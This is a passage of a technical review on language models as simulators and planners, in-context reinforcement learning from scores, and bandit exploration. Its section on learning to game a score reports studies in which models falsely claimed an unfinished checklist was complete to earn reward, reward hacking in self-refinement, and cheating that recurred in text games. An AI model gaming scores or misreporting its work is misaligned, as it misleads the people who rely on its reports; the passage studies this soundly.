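The model needs about 99.65% accuracy per step for nine out of ten 30-step rollouts to be right. The chess model comes close even on randomly generated boards unlike anything in normal play, writing the correct next position 99.6% of the time.

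The formula can be too optimistic because each prediction becomes the input for the next, so an error may put the model in a situation where it predicts poorly. It can also be too pessimistic because many errors don't affect the decision. For example, if the model misplaces a block that is irrelevant to the goal, the plan may still work.

Running more simulations helps only partly. It averages out random variation between rollouts, but a tree search normally stores the predicted state at each node and reuses it. If that state is wrong, every simulation that passes through the node repeats the error. Planning again after every real step, as In-Context Policy Iteration does, works better because each search starts from the true state. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists returning to observed evidence among the methods that help, but concludes that none eliminates the problem.

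### Measured accuracy of language models as simulators

The first systematic measurements were discouraging. In *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 on transitions from 31 text games. When the game state changed, GPT-4 predicted the complete next state correctly at most 59.9% of the time. It was better at predicting the direct effects of an action (up to 77.1%), such as a tap turning on, than changes the environment then produced on its own (up to 49.7%), such as the running water filling a cup in the sink. The researchers calculated that after ten state-changing steps the simulation would be right less than 1% of the time.

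Newer models do better, but with prompting alone they are still far from accurate enough for long rollouts. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared prompted models with a much smaller one that they trained on at least 40,000 recorded attempts per environment. The table gives the percentage of next states that each model predicted exactly.

| Model | ALFWorld (household tasks) | SciWorld (science tasks) | TextWorld (text adventures) | WebShop (online shopping) |
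|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, three examples | 67.1 | 49.4 | 44.3 | 65.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | 77.0 | 73.1 | 49.1 | 56.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after training | 99.9 | 98.6 | 70.6 | 79.1 |

Exact matching can reject correct predictions, because the same state can have several correct descriptions. For a more useful test, Li and colleagues let agents act inside the trained simulator and then replayed the same actions in the real environment. In TextWorld, the replayed actions succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 99% for agents that acted in the real environment. If every description had to match exactly, an accuracy of 70.6% would leave only 18% of five-step rollouts intact. In WebShop, where search results are hard to predict, replayed actions succeeded only 20% of the time, compared with 30% for agents in the real environment. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) adds that an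 agent may choose a different action in a predicted state even when the state's wording closely matches the real one.

Two benchmarks from September 2026 tested models that had to build on their own predictions. In *CTE-Bench* (2026), the model has to predict how a change would affect the later responses of a software service that keeps track of earlier requests. Four current models scored between 54.3% and 61.7% when they could see the correct earlier responses, and between 23.2% and 33.2% when they could not. In free rollouts, the first error typically came within three calls.

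*World Agent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models could predict which details of a simulated world would change, and to what. Three small, cheap models scored 0.41 to 0.52 out of 1 when they acted in the world and received feedback as they went. They scored 0.14 to 0.16 when they had to predict the consequences of a whole plan in advance.

How accurately a model simulates depends heavily on whether it writes out intermediate steps, so these results don't mean that current models can't simulate accurately. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on predicting what computer programs would do. The model was right 74.8% of the time with reasoning set to high and 25.2% with reasoning off. The gap was larger when it had to give the program's internal state at a checkpoint, at roughly 65% against 10%.

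### Training on written search

A model can also write out an entire search, including the predicted states, the comparisons and the decisions to turn back. In *Beyond A\**, Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) trained transformers from scratch to do this for mazes and for Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. The training text came from A\*, a standard search algorithm. In a maze, A\* keeps a list of squares it has reached but not yet examined, and repeatedly examines the one with the lowest sum of steps taken so far and estimated steps remaining. The training text recorded each square when the algorithm added it to the list and again when it examined it, along with both numbers, and ended with the shortest path.

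Other models learned from the same problems but saw only the final paths. On mazes, the models trained on traces did much better when training data was scarce, and they handled larger mazes better. For over 90% of the test mazes, they wrote traces thousands of tokens long without a wrong token. For a trace of 2,000 tokens, this requires an accuracy of more than 99.99% per token. Lehnert and colleagues attribute the lack of compounding errors to attention, which gives the model access to everything it has written so far. It also helps that A* follows fixed rules, so if ties are broken consistently, each token follows from the ones before it.

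In Sokoban, the written search made less difference. A model with 45 million parameters found a shortest solution for 90.8% of the test puzzles when trained on search traces and 86.8% when trained only on solutions. A solution-only model with 757 million parameters reached 92.2%. A model can therefore produce good plans without writing out a search. It may look ahead internally, or it may have learned patterns that make looking ahead unnecessary.

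Lehnert and colleagues then taught the small model to search more efficiently. They had it write 32 traces for each training puzzle, kept the shortest one that ended in an optimal plan, and trained it on those traces. After three rounds, the resulting model, Searchformer, found optimal plans for 93.7% of the test puzzles. Its traces were on average 26.8% shorter than those of A*, so it was no longer copying the algorithm step by step.

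Training on messy, often unsuccessful searches can also work. *Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used Countdown, a game in which the player combines numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. With the numbers 3, 4, 5 and 10 and a target of 38, a search might start with 3 × 10 = 30 and 30 + 4 = 34, fail because 34 and 5 cannot make 38, and eventually go back and try 4 × 10 = 40, 40 + 3 = 43 and 43 − 5 = 38.

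One model learned from 500,000 written searches, only 57% of which reached the target. Another learned from correct solutions to the same 500,000 problems. On new problems, the model trained on searches solved 51.27%, and the model trained on solutions solved 25.73%. The model trained on searches made about two arithmetic errors per attempt, but after an error on one branch of a search, it can still find the answer on another.

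Schultz and colleagues also trained the same model on chess search trees written as text, so that a single call produced both the tree and the chosen move. The model played better as they asked for broader and deeper trees. In one example, it initially preferred a move that would lose or draw, then looked one step further along its three best options and found the only winning move.

### Planning problems in unfamiliar words

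Large language models are trained on many descriptions of stacking blocks and delivering parcels, so a correct plan might come from familiar phrasing. Researchers test this by renaming the objects, the actions and the facts that describe each state while leaving the rules unchanged. Renaming does not affect a conventional planning program, which uses names only as labels.

The best-known version is PlanBench's Mystery Blocksworld, which replaces the usual terms with misleading English words. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, tested models on 600 small problems with three to five blocks. The best conventional language model solved 62.6% with the normal names, but no conventional model reached 5% with the misleading ones. Giving GPT-4 a dictionary that translated the new words back raised its score only to 10%. If the misleading words had been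 all that kept GPT-4 from planning from the rules, the dictionary should have helped much more.

The same paper tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Reasoning models are trained to write long intermediate text before they answer. The model solved 97.8% of the problems with normal names, 52.8% with misleading names and 37.3% with random strings. On larger problems, which needed 20 to 40 moves, it solved only 23.6% even with normal names. When Valmeekam and colleagues made the goal impossible, it labeled the problem unsolvable in 27% of cases, and in 54% it wrote a full plan, which was necessarily wrong.

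These results no longer show what the best models can do. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, created 360 new problems of eight kinds, some far larger than those in PlanBench. They gave the models no tools and checked every plan with a program. The table shows how many problems each model solved.

| Solver | Normal names | Random strings |
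|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 6% of its successes when the names changed, compared with 26% for GPT-5 and 41% for DeepSeek-R1. Memory may have helped, because its written reasoning shows that it recognised four of the eight kinds of problem from their structure alone. For example, it identified Sokoban from the grid and the pushing. But memory cannot account for most of the result, because the score fell by 7 both on the four kinds it recognised (from 104 to 97) and on the four it did not (from 141 to 134).

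Success under renaming shows that a model can work from the stated rules without familiar words, but not that it compares alternatives. In Blocksworld, Gemini often unstacks every block onto the table and then builds the goal from the bottom up, which always works and requires little search. Long plans are not good evidence of search either. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) notes that long plans for moving balls between rooms repeat a simple pattern, while short Blocksworld plans can require reasoning about goals that interfere with each other.

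Failure under renaming is just as easy to overinterpret. It shows that a model's success depended on the original wording, but that wording may have helped the model track the state rather than recall a plan. Without that help, the model may need more text to reach the same answer. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote substantially more on the renamed problems, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens. *EvoPlan* (2026) reports that misleading names also lengthened the reasoning of a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, which needed a larger token budget to do well.

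A tight limit on output can therefore make renaming look more damaging than it is. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) renamed a growing share of the terms in Blocksworld and allowed the model 2,048 tokens per answer. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with no renaming to 40.0% with every term renamed. The model never refused to answer, and the extra failures were plans with garbled or impossible moves. The model may have made these errors because it lost track of the rules or the state, so they are weak evidence about whether it was comparing plans.

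### Whether the written search produces the answer

Models plan and simulate better when they write before answering. The text might be a real search whose result the model gives as its answer, or the extra tokens might help by giving the network more computation, regardless of their content.

*Beyond Semantics* (2025) tested this by swapping traces between problems in the training data, so that each problem was paired with an unrelated search. Models trained on this data performed about as well as models trained on the correct traces, and often better, especially on problems unlike those in training. They still wrote invalid traces but reached correct solutions, so they cannot have found those solutions through the searches they wrote.

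Reasoning models could behave similarly. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) notes that developers usually reward them only for correct final answers, so this training doesn't require the intermediate text to be a valid search. The swapped-trace result doesn't prove that the intermediate text is irrelevant, though, because a model that can solve a problem without a valid trace may still rely on one for harder problems.

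The evidence that written search causes the model's success is stronger in Countdown than in chess. Gandhi and colleagues counted a Countdown problem as solved only if the correct steps appeared in the search itself, so the text of every successful search contains the solution. In chess, a larger written tree gives the model both more relevant information and more tokens to compute with, and either could improve its play.

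Editing the text partway through would distinguish between these explanations. For example, a researcher could let a model write half of a maze search, change one number so that a short route appears long, and let the model continue. If the final path comes from the written search, the model should avoid that route. If it still takes the route, it must have worked out the path another way, either from the maze in the prompt or by looking ahead without writing anything down.

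## Whether rewards or examples drive improvement in language models

In the simplest form of in-context reinforcement learning, a language model attempts a task, gets a score, and tries again with its earlier attempts and their scores in the prompt. This requires no simulator or search, and the model's results often improve. The scores could cause this improvement by indicating which attempts to build on. But the attempts could also help regardless of their scores, by showing the right format or supplying useful pieces to copy.

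### Improvement from scores alone

Song, Moeini and colleagues argue in *Reward Is Enough* that the scores drive the improvement. They tested GPT-4.1 on the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. The same model, with a different prompt, scored each step from 0 (24 is now impossible) to 3 (24 is certain). Before each new attempt, the model saw all its earlier attempts with these scores. The researchers alternated between asking for a completely different attempt and asking for one that would score higher.

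The model solved 90% of 100 problems at least once within 50 attempts. It solved 49% with independent attempts and 47% with attempts guided by its own written criticism.

Asking a model for a different answer each time makes its attempts more varied, and variety alone makes a lucky success more likely. Song and colleagues therefore ran a version that always asked for a different answer and showed no scores. Its best results were significantly worse than those of the normal version. Performance also dropped when they set every score to zero, but a prompt full of zeros indicates that every attempt failed, so it does more than remove information. Random scores would have been a cleaner control, but they did not try false scores.

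In another test, the scores gave the model information it could not have learned in training. GPT-4.1 mini received the titles of 30 papers published after its training data ended, and had to write their abstracts. The score measured how much of the real abstract's wording appeared in the attempt. It reached 0.59 over 200 attempts, while the best of 1,024 independent attempts scored 0.44. Recall of the abstracts cannot explain this, so the model probably used the scores to keep wording that matched. The measure does not penalise extra words, though, so longer abstracts could account for some of the rise. The model could also have achieved this without planning, by keeping what scored well and varying the rest.

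Song and colleagues tested whether rewards affect attention inside another model, Qwen3-32B. They randomly labelled past responses with a reward of 1 or 10 and measured how much attention each response received, compared with a prompt in which every reward was 1. Of the 2,048 attention heads measured, the units that carry out attention in parallel within each layer, 597 varied their attention with the reward, compared with about 102 expected by chance. Of these, 249 attended more to high-reward responses and 348 to low-reward ones. The labels were random, so differences in response quality cannot explain the pattern. The rewards clearly affect attention, but researchers would need to change these heads' activity to find out whether the heads affect the model's answers.

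### Learning categories from right and wrong answers

*LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (Monea, Bosselut and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of rewards more directly. In one of its tasks, a model sorts customers' questions to a bank into 77 categories without seeing a list of the categories. After each answer, the prompt states in words whether the answer was correct. Each question is a separate one-step episode, as in a bandit problem.

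Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, did not learn when the prompt accumulated all its past answers. When an outer program discarded the wrong answers and showed a random tenth of the correct ones with each new question, its accuracy rose from 17.2% to 66.0% over 10,000 questions. It scored 84.6% when the prompt held as many correct examples from the dataset as would fit.

This method needs rewards, but only the program acts on them. The model sees only correct examples, as in ordinary in-context learning, and doesn't need to read the feedback. Monea and colleagues call the similarity to ordinary in-context learning "cosmetic" because the model has to find the correct answers itself, by exploring. That is a good reason to describe the whole system as reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show whether the model itself learns from rewards.

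Another version provides better evidence. It showed the model a random tenth of all its past answers, right and wrong, and Monea and colleagues varied the feedback. The table gives Llama's final accuracy on the bank questions and on a second set of user requests with 150 categories.

| Feedback in the prompt | Bank questions | User requests |
|---|---|---|
| No past answers (starting accuracy) | 17.2% | 24.6% |
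| True | 45.8% | 58.2% |
| True, but with 10% inverted | 39.4% | 58.6% |
| None | 30.8% | 38.8% |
| All inverted | 28.2% | 44.8% |

The past answers helped on their own, although Monea and colleagues describe the gains without true feedback as negligible. With no feedback, accuracy rose by about 14 points on each task. True feedback more than doubled the gain, to 29 and 34 points. On the user requests, inverted feedback worked better than none, which is hard to explain if the model treated the feedback as correct.

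Past answers may help without feedback because the category names are meaningful. When Monea and colleagues replaced the names with arbitrary numbered labels, the model no longer improved without rewards. When the program kept only correct answers, Llama's accuracy on the bank questions still rose from 2.0% to 45.4%.

Research on ordinary in-context learning had already found that examples can help even when their labels are wrong. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min et al., 2022) replaced the correct labels in prompts with random ones, and performance barely dropped on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. The examples helped by showing which labels were possible, what the inputs looked like and how to format an answer.

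### False, random and missing rewards

Kwon and colleagues suspected that a reward in the prompt is just another label of this kind. In their main experiment, Qwen-3.5-9B worked on 40 tasks from each of three collections. Two contained short programming problems, where the reward was the share of tests passed. The third was ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. The model made 50 attempts at each programming problem and 10 at each science task. For programming, each prompt showed up to ten randomly chosen past attempts.

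The model improved by nearly the same amount whether the rewards were true, flipped, random or missing. The table shows how much higher the final scores were with true rewards, and 95% confidence intervals are in brackets. Programming scores run from 0 to 1, and ScienceWorld scores spanned about 80 points.

| True rewards compared with | MBPP+ (programming) | HumanEval+ (programming) | ScienceWorld |
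|---|---|---|---|
| Random rewards | 0.028 (−0.042 to 0.098) | 0.005 (−0.064 to 0.075) | −0.76 (−9.40 to 7.86) |
| No rewards | 0.014 (−0.064 to 0.091) | 0.037 (−0.056 to 0.130) | 1.96 (−6.73 to 10.64) |

None of these differences is distinguishable from zero, but the intervals are fairly wide. On HumanEval+, for example, the data are compatible with true rewards raising the share of tests passed by 13 percentage points. Kwon and colleagues accept that a small benefit is possible. On the programming problems, the model did slightly worse with flipped rewards, which present the best attempts as the worst, than with true ones. It still did much better with flipped rewards than with no past attempts.

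In a further ScienceWorld experiment, Kwon and colleagues replaced the numerical rewards with four phrases ranging from "failure" to "success". Flipping the rewards now clearly hurt performance. Monea and colleagues also gave feedback in words, which may be one reason the feedback had a larger effect in their study.

The rewards in that study also gave the model more information. The labels were arbitrary numbers, so the model could learn which number went with which kind of question only from the feedback. But a programming problem describes what the program has to do, so a model can often judge an attempt without seeing its score.

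### Why so few cases counted as reward-sensitive

A growing record complicates the comparison because different rewards lead to different attempts, which then enter the record. Kwon and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which the record held the same five attempts in every condition and only the rewards differed. They tested six models on 60 programming problems, for a total of 360 task-model pairs.

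A pair counted as reward-sensitive if its score with true rewards was higher than its scores with random rewards, with flipped rewards and with no record. Only 14 pairs (3.9%) met this condition. In 133 pairs, the record with true rewards helped, but random or flipped rewards did at least as well. In the other 213, the record with true rewards did not help.

Useless rewards alone cannot explain a figure as low as 3.9%. If neither the record nor the rewards had any effect and no two scores were ever equal, each of the four conditions would come first in a quarter of the pairs by chance. True rewards would then come first in about 90 pairs, but they came first in only 14.

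The most likely explanation is that many scores were tied, since a tie for first place counts against reward sensitivity. Ties are common on problems that a model always or never solves, because its score is the same whatever the rewards. True rewards may instead have often done worse than false ones, but the average scores show no sign of this.

The record did not help in 213 of the pairs, so they provide little evidence about the rewards, because there was no improvement to explain. If the three kinds of reward were interchangeable and never tied, true rewards would come first in at least a third of the remaining 147 pairs, or at least 49. Ties must therefore have been common here too.

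Kwon and colleagues also applied these categories to the experiment with a growing record. On MBPP+, half of the tasks that improved were reward-sensitive, which they describe as "only 50%". But by luck alone, the share would be a third or somewhat more, and ties would lower it. So this result isn't evidence against a benefit from rewards, and it may suggest a modest one. The average scores are better evidence than either of these counts.

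### How past attempts attract copies

If a model learns from rewards, it should repeat its good attempts and avoid its bad ones. Kwon and colleagues tested this on programming problems, using records of ten attempts. They picked the best or worst attempt and measured how much including it in the record raised its log-probability per token. They also generated 500 programs per condition and counted how many had the same structure as the chosen attempt.

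| Record | Rise for worst attempt | Rise for best attempt | Copies of worst | Copies of best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Attempts without rewards | 0.416 | 0.162 | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Attempts with true rewards | 0.360 | 0.173 | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Chosen attempt's reward flipped | 0.474 | 0.145 | 3.0% | 1.6% |

A rise of 0.416 makes each token about 1.5 times as likely on average. The worst attempt therefore became much more likely just because the model had seen it. Adding a reward changed the rise by at most 0.058, or about 14%. Kwon and colleagues conclude that rewards push the model in the right direction, but only weakly.

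This comparison somewhat understates the effect of the rewards. The difference between true and flipped rewards is 0.474 − 0.360 = 0.114, or 27% of the rise. Rewards also affected copying. Without them, the model copied the worst attempt more often than the best, and true rewards reversed the order. The model was almost twice as likely to copy the best attempt with its true reward as with a flipped one.

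The order of the attempts had a larger effect. Moving the best attempt to the end of the record raised the rate at which the model copied it from 3.0% to 13.2%, while moving the worst attempt to the end raised its rate only from 2.5% to 3.2%. If the model had just copied the latest attempt, both rates would have risen by similar amounts. The model must therefore have distinguished good attempts from bad ones, either by their rewards or by the quality of the code. Repeating the test with flipped rewards would show which of the two it used.

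The model was much worse at avoiding failures. Without the record, 16.3% of its programs happened to match one of the ten attempts, compared with 30.5% when it saw the record with true rewards. When Kwon and colleagues labelled all ten attempts as failures, the rate fell only to about 27%, and an explicit instruction to try something different left it at about 30%. This looks much more like imitation than learning from mistakes.

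### Attempts with their contents scrambled

Kwon and colleagues then damaged the past attempts to find out which features mattered. On MBPP+, the average score was 0.245 with intact attempts from an earlier run. It was 0.243 when they reordered the middle lines of each program, 0.251 when they mixed lines from different programs, and 0.242 when they inserted a random token that caused a syntax error. Replacing the attempts with ones at a different problem lowered the score to 0.122. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the model relies on the surface form of relevant attempts and doesn't need their content to be correct.

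However, this comparison has no score for a model without a record, so it's unclear how much the intact attempts helped. In the earlier fixed-record experiment, true-reward records did not improve the same model's results on 41 of 60 problems. If intact attempts barely helped, damaging them could hardly lower the scores. A scrambled program also keeps more than its surface form, since it may still contain most of the names and operations a correct solution needs.

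The ScienceWorld results bear more directly on planning. Shuffling the middle steps of an attempt destroys the evidence of what each action led to, so a model that used the record to predict consequences should have scored lower with shuffled attempts. The tested model averaged −38.6 with shuffled attempts and −42.2 with intact ones, a difference within the normal variation, which suggests that it did not plan from the record. But it scored about the same (−43.0) with attempts at a different science task, so the intact attempts may not have taught it anything specific to the task.

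These findings come from models with 4 to 9 billion parameters and mid-range commercial models. Kwon and colleagues did not test any model known to have more than 100 billion parameters, and they say their conclusions may not extend to written summaries of past attempts or to rewards that conflict with a model's habits. Other studies provide some evidence on such summaries and rewards.

### Turning scores into written advice

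*Reflexion* (2023), by Shinn and colleagues, introduced the best-known method based on summaries. After an attempt, the model uses its score to write an account of what went wrong, which is included in the next prompt. The method raised success on simulated household tasks by 22 percentage points over 12 rounds. It also improved results by 20% on questions that require combining several facts and by up to 11% on programming problems.

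Written summaries seem to prevent the copying that raw attempts cause. When Kwon and colleagues replaced the raw attempts with summaries, only about 12% of the model's programs matched an earlier attempt, fewer than when the model had no record of earlier attempts. On ScienceWorld, though, summaries worked about as well as raw attempts with true rewards, so less copying did not improve results there.

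A summary can help only if the model correctly identifies what went wrong. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of such methods, identifies feedback quality as the main limitation and notes that self-criticism cannot supply knowledge the model lacks.

*RefineBench* (2025) shows how much the content of feedback matters. Over five rounds of revising its answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 29.5% to 31.3% when it had to find the faults itself. When it received the evaluation criteria, it reached 75.8%. The criteria describe what a good answer should contain, so using them is closer to following instructions than to learning from rewards.

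Scores can also rise over repeated attempts mainly because of the model's prior knowledge. In *Greedy Is a Strong Default* (2026), language models repeatedly proposed settings for training other machine learning systems. Most of the improvement came in the first round, and later rounds added little even though the models had a longer record to learn from.

### Learning to game a score

A reward that conflicts with a model's habits is a clearer test. If every past attempt in the context is honest and only dishonesty earns a reward, a model that imitates its past attempts should stay honest. In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) set up this conflict by asking OpenAI models to check whether every item on a list had been completed before an experiment began. Some items had not, but the model could earn the reward only by making the list look complete. After each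 low reward, the model wrote a reflection on how to improve and tried again.

GPT-4o mini never gamed this task in 10,000 single attempts, but it did in 2% of 512 series of attempts. GPT-4o gamed it in 0.2% of single attempts. With repeated attempts and reflection, the other models, including two early reasoning models, gamed it at rates of up to 97%.

The models cannot have copied this strategy from the context, because each series ended as soon as an attempt succeeded. They had to work out what would earn a higher reward. In one published example, a version of GPT-4o mini already trained on easier gaming tasks first reported honestly that the list was incomplete. It then wrote a plan to claim the list was complete and carried it out. This is planning, since the model considered the consequences of a different action before taking it.

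However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. Unlike in a single attempt, the model received both a low reward and a request to reflect on how to do better. The request alone may have led it to try something else, and honest alternatives could never succeed. Asking for the same reflection without showing a reward would separate the two influences.

False feedback can also lead models away from correct answers. *COBALT* (2026) gave models incorrect test cases for programming problems and found that even the latest models often changed correct programs to satisfy them. Flipped rewards had only a weak effect in Kwon and colleagues' study, probably because a low number indicates only that something is wrong, while a test case specifies which output to produce.

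Reward hacking occurs when a system raises its score without doing the task better. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) defines it for essays as a significant divergence between the scores given by a model grading the revisions and those given by human readers using the same criteria. The problem is common in programs that repeatedly improve code. In an earlier study reprinted in *SpecBench* (2026), Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues found gains on the measured score without gains on the real task in 73.8% of runs on one benchmark and 46.8% on another. But these figures describe whole systems, and a program that keeps the highest-scoring version could produce the same result even if the model ignored the scores.

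*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on text games designed to reveal cheating. When the models kept a memory across games, cheating tended to recur once it had started. A model could repeat a trick because it had learned that the trick was rewarded, or because it was imitating an example in its context. Editing the memory so that the cheating appears to have lost the game would distinguish these explanations, since only an imitator should then continue to cheat.

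## Exploration by language models

Most of the experiments on reward labels tested whether a model uses the scores in its record. An agent that learns by trial and error also has to produce that record by choosing which actions to try. If it never tries the best action, it cannot learn that the action is best, even if it uses rewards well.

### A bandit with five arms

Suppose a bandit has five arms. One pays a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, and the other four pay 1 with probability 0.4. A greedy learner tries each arm once, then always picks the arm with the highest average reward so far.

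The best arm gives no reward on its first trial with probability 0.4, and at least one of the other arms gives a reward on its first trial with probability 1 − 0.6⁴ = 0.87. If both happen, the learner never returns to the best arm, because that arm's average stays at 0 and the average of any arm that has given a reward stays above 0. The chance of this is 0.4 × 0.87 = 35%, and later unlucky runs add to it. A learner stuck on a worse arm earns on average 0.2 less per round than the best arm would give, while one that chose at random would earn 0.16 less.

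Telling the arms apart takes many trials. Even after 48 pulls of each, the expected gap between the best arm and another is only twice its standard error. A good learner therefore keeps returning to arms that look bad, but less and less often.

Upper confidence bound (UCB) and Thompson sampling are two standard algorithms for exploration in bandit problems. UCB adds to each arm's average payout a bonus that shrinks as the arm gets more pulls, much like the exploration bonus in tree search. Thompson sampling draws a payout rate for each arm from the probability distribution over its possible rates, given the results so far, and plays the arm with the highest draw. Suppose there are two arms and all rates are equally likely at first. If one arm has then paid on two of three pulls and the other has failed on its only pull, Thompson sampling still plays the second arm 20% of the time.

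### How language models choose arms

Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on this bandit in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* The prompt described five buttons, listed the earlier choices and rewards, and asked for the next choice. GPT-4 did best, but it usually failed with the most basic prompt. In more than 60% of its 20 runs, each lasting 500 rounds, it chose the best button only a few times and then never again.

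The researchers tried ten versions of the prompt and settings on GPT-4. With seven of them, in 20% to 70% of runs, the model never chose the best arm in the second half. With two others, the model gave a probability for each arm instead of a single choice, and it kept spreading its choices almost evenly. The only version that worked included a hint to explore, a request for step-by-step reasoning, and each arm's average reward and number of pulls in place of the raw history.

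The table compares this version with others over 200 rounds. Reward ranges from 0 (always choosing a worse arm) to 1 (always choosing the best arm).

| Agent | Runs that never chose the best arm in the second half | Median reward |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 0% | 0.59 |
| UCB | 2% | 0.70 |
| Greedy algorithm | 47% | 0.60 |
| GPT-4, hint and reasoning, raw history | 12% | 0.65 |
| GPT-4, hint and reasoning, summarised history | 3% | 0.54 |

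The successful version had the lowest median reward, because exploration reduces reward at first and 200 rounds are too few to make up the loss. The greedy algorithm's median also does not reflect the runs that went wrong. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore judged the prompts mainly by whether the model abandoned the best arm.

The summary was essential, and ordinary code produced it. Producing one is easy with five arms, but a table of averages summarises very little when there are many situations and each action has been tried only a few times in each.

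With the basic prompt, GPT-4 took the arm with the highest average reward in only 52% of rounds, compared with 62% for Thompson sampling, so it was not simply greedy. It tended to stay with one arm for several rounds at a time, which looks more like repetition than a choice based on rewards.

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, gave Gemma 2 models histories in which one arm appeared many times. The model with 2 billion parameters chose the most frequent arm 96% of the time, even when its rewards were low. The model with 27 billion parameters did so only 14% of the time, but it was greedy, strongly favouring the arm with the best rewards so far.

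The models' greedy choices left many arms untried. In games with ten arms and 50 rounds, the smallest model tried four arms on average and the larger ones 6.5, and they tried hardly any new arms after the first ten rounds. Without written reasoning, all of them tried about 2.5 arms. The largest model's greedy choices show that it used the rewards, since a bandit provides no other information for judging the arms. The programming problems on which Kwon and colleagues found little effect of reward labels do provide other information.

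The models also often failed to act on their own reasoning. Their written reasoning was correct 87% of the time, but in 64% of those cases they still took the greedy action.

### Help and training from bandit algorithms

Nie, Su and colleagues (2024), in *EVOLvE*, measured how much help a model needs to explore well. They used 16 bandit tasks and a film recommendation task in which the best choice depends on the user. An agent's win rate is the percentage of comparisons with other agents in which it earned significantly more reward.

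| Help given to the model | Gemini 1.5 Flash, bandits | Gemini 1.5 Pro, bandits | Flash, films | Pro, films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw history | 27.7 | 45.5 | 0.0 | 7.1 |
| Average and number of pulls for each arm | 34.8 | 60.0 | – | – |
| UCB's reward estimate and bonus for each action | 32.2 | 59.6 | 46.4 | 64.3 |
| Training on UCB's choices (best version) | 65.6 | – | 89.3 | – |
| No language model, only UCB | 90.6 | 90.6 | 96.4 | 96.4 |

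When the prompt includes UCB's numbers, a model only has to add two numbers for each action and pick the action with the largest sum. Both models still won far less often than UCB, so miscounting a long history cannot be the only cause of their failure.

Nie and colleagues also counted how often each agent chose the best arm over 1,000 rounds of the bandits with yes-or-no rewards. UCB chose it 65.0% of the time, Flash with summaries 10.7%, and Flash with UCB's numbers 16.8%. The tasks had either five or twenty arms, so random choice would average about 12.5%.

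Training was more effective than advice. After learning to predict UCB's choices, Flash did better than the larger Pro model. Training on easy tasks with five arms also raised Flash's win rate on hard tasks with twenty arms from 34.0% to 48.4%. Imitating UCB, which explores, required Flash to reproduce how UCB's choices change as evidence accumulates.

Schmied and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead, rewarding Gemma 2 for reasoning that led to good choices. The models explored more and acted on their reasoning more often, but their exploration was still suboptimal.

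### Posterior sampling with three language models

Another solution is to put the exploration strategy in an outer program. Arumugam and Griffiths did this with posterior sampling for reinforcement learning, which extends Thompson sampling to tasks with several states. The agent draws one hypothesis about the whole task, acts for an episode as if it were true, and then updates its beliefs.

The program assigns each part of the algorithm to a separate language model call:

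- The sampler reads a text describing what the agent knows and how uncertain it is, and writes one specific hypothesis about the task.
- The actor reads this hypothesis and the current state, and chooses the action that would be best if the hypothesis were true.
- The posterior updater reads the old description and the record of the finished episode, and writes a new description.

For example, consider an agent trying to open a combination lock whose code has three different digits, which allows 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 possibilities. After each digit, the agent learns whether that digit is in the right place, belongs elsewhere in the code or does not occur. Suppose the agent enters 123 and learns that 1 belongs elsewhere, 2 is in the right place and 3 does not occur. The code must then end in 21, which leaves seven possibilities for the first digit. The updater records this, the sampler might propose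 421, and the actor enters it.

None of the three prompts contains an instruction to explore. The agent explores because the sampler proposes possibilities not yet ruled out. However, posterior sampling never tries a code already ruled out, even when that would be more informative. With seven possible codes left, the agent may need seven more attempts. Entering 456 and then 078 would test six of the possible first digits, so the agent could identify the code by its fourth attempt.

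For the five-armed bandit, Arumugam and Griffiths described the initial beliefs in words as a uniform distribution for each arm. The updater then counted successes and failures without being instructed to. GPT-4o was less reliable at sampling. Even at a temperature of 1, the hypotheses in many runs favoured the arm with the most successes so far, which made the agent nearly greedy.

Raising the sampler's temperature to 1.2 made it behave more like Thompson sampling, and its regret over 100 rounds was lower than Thompson sampling's. But the comparison used only 20 runs of the language model system, and a short game can favour an agent that explores too little.

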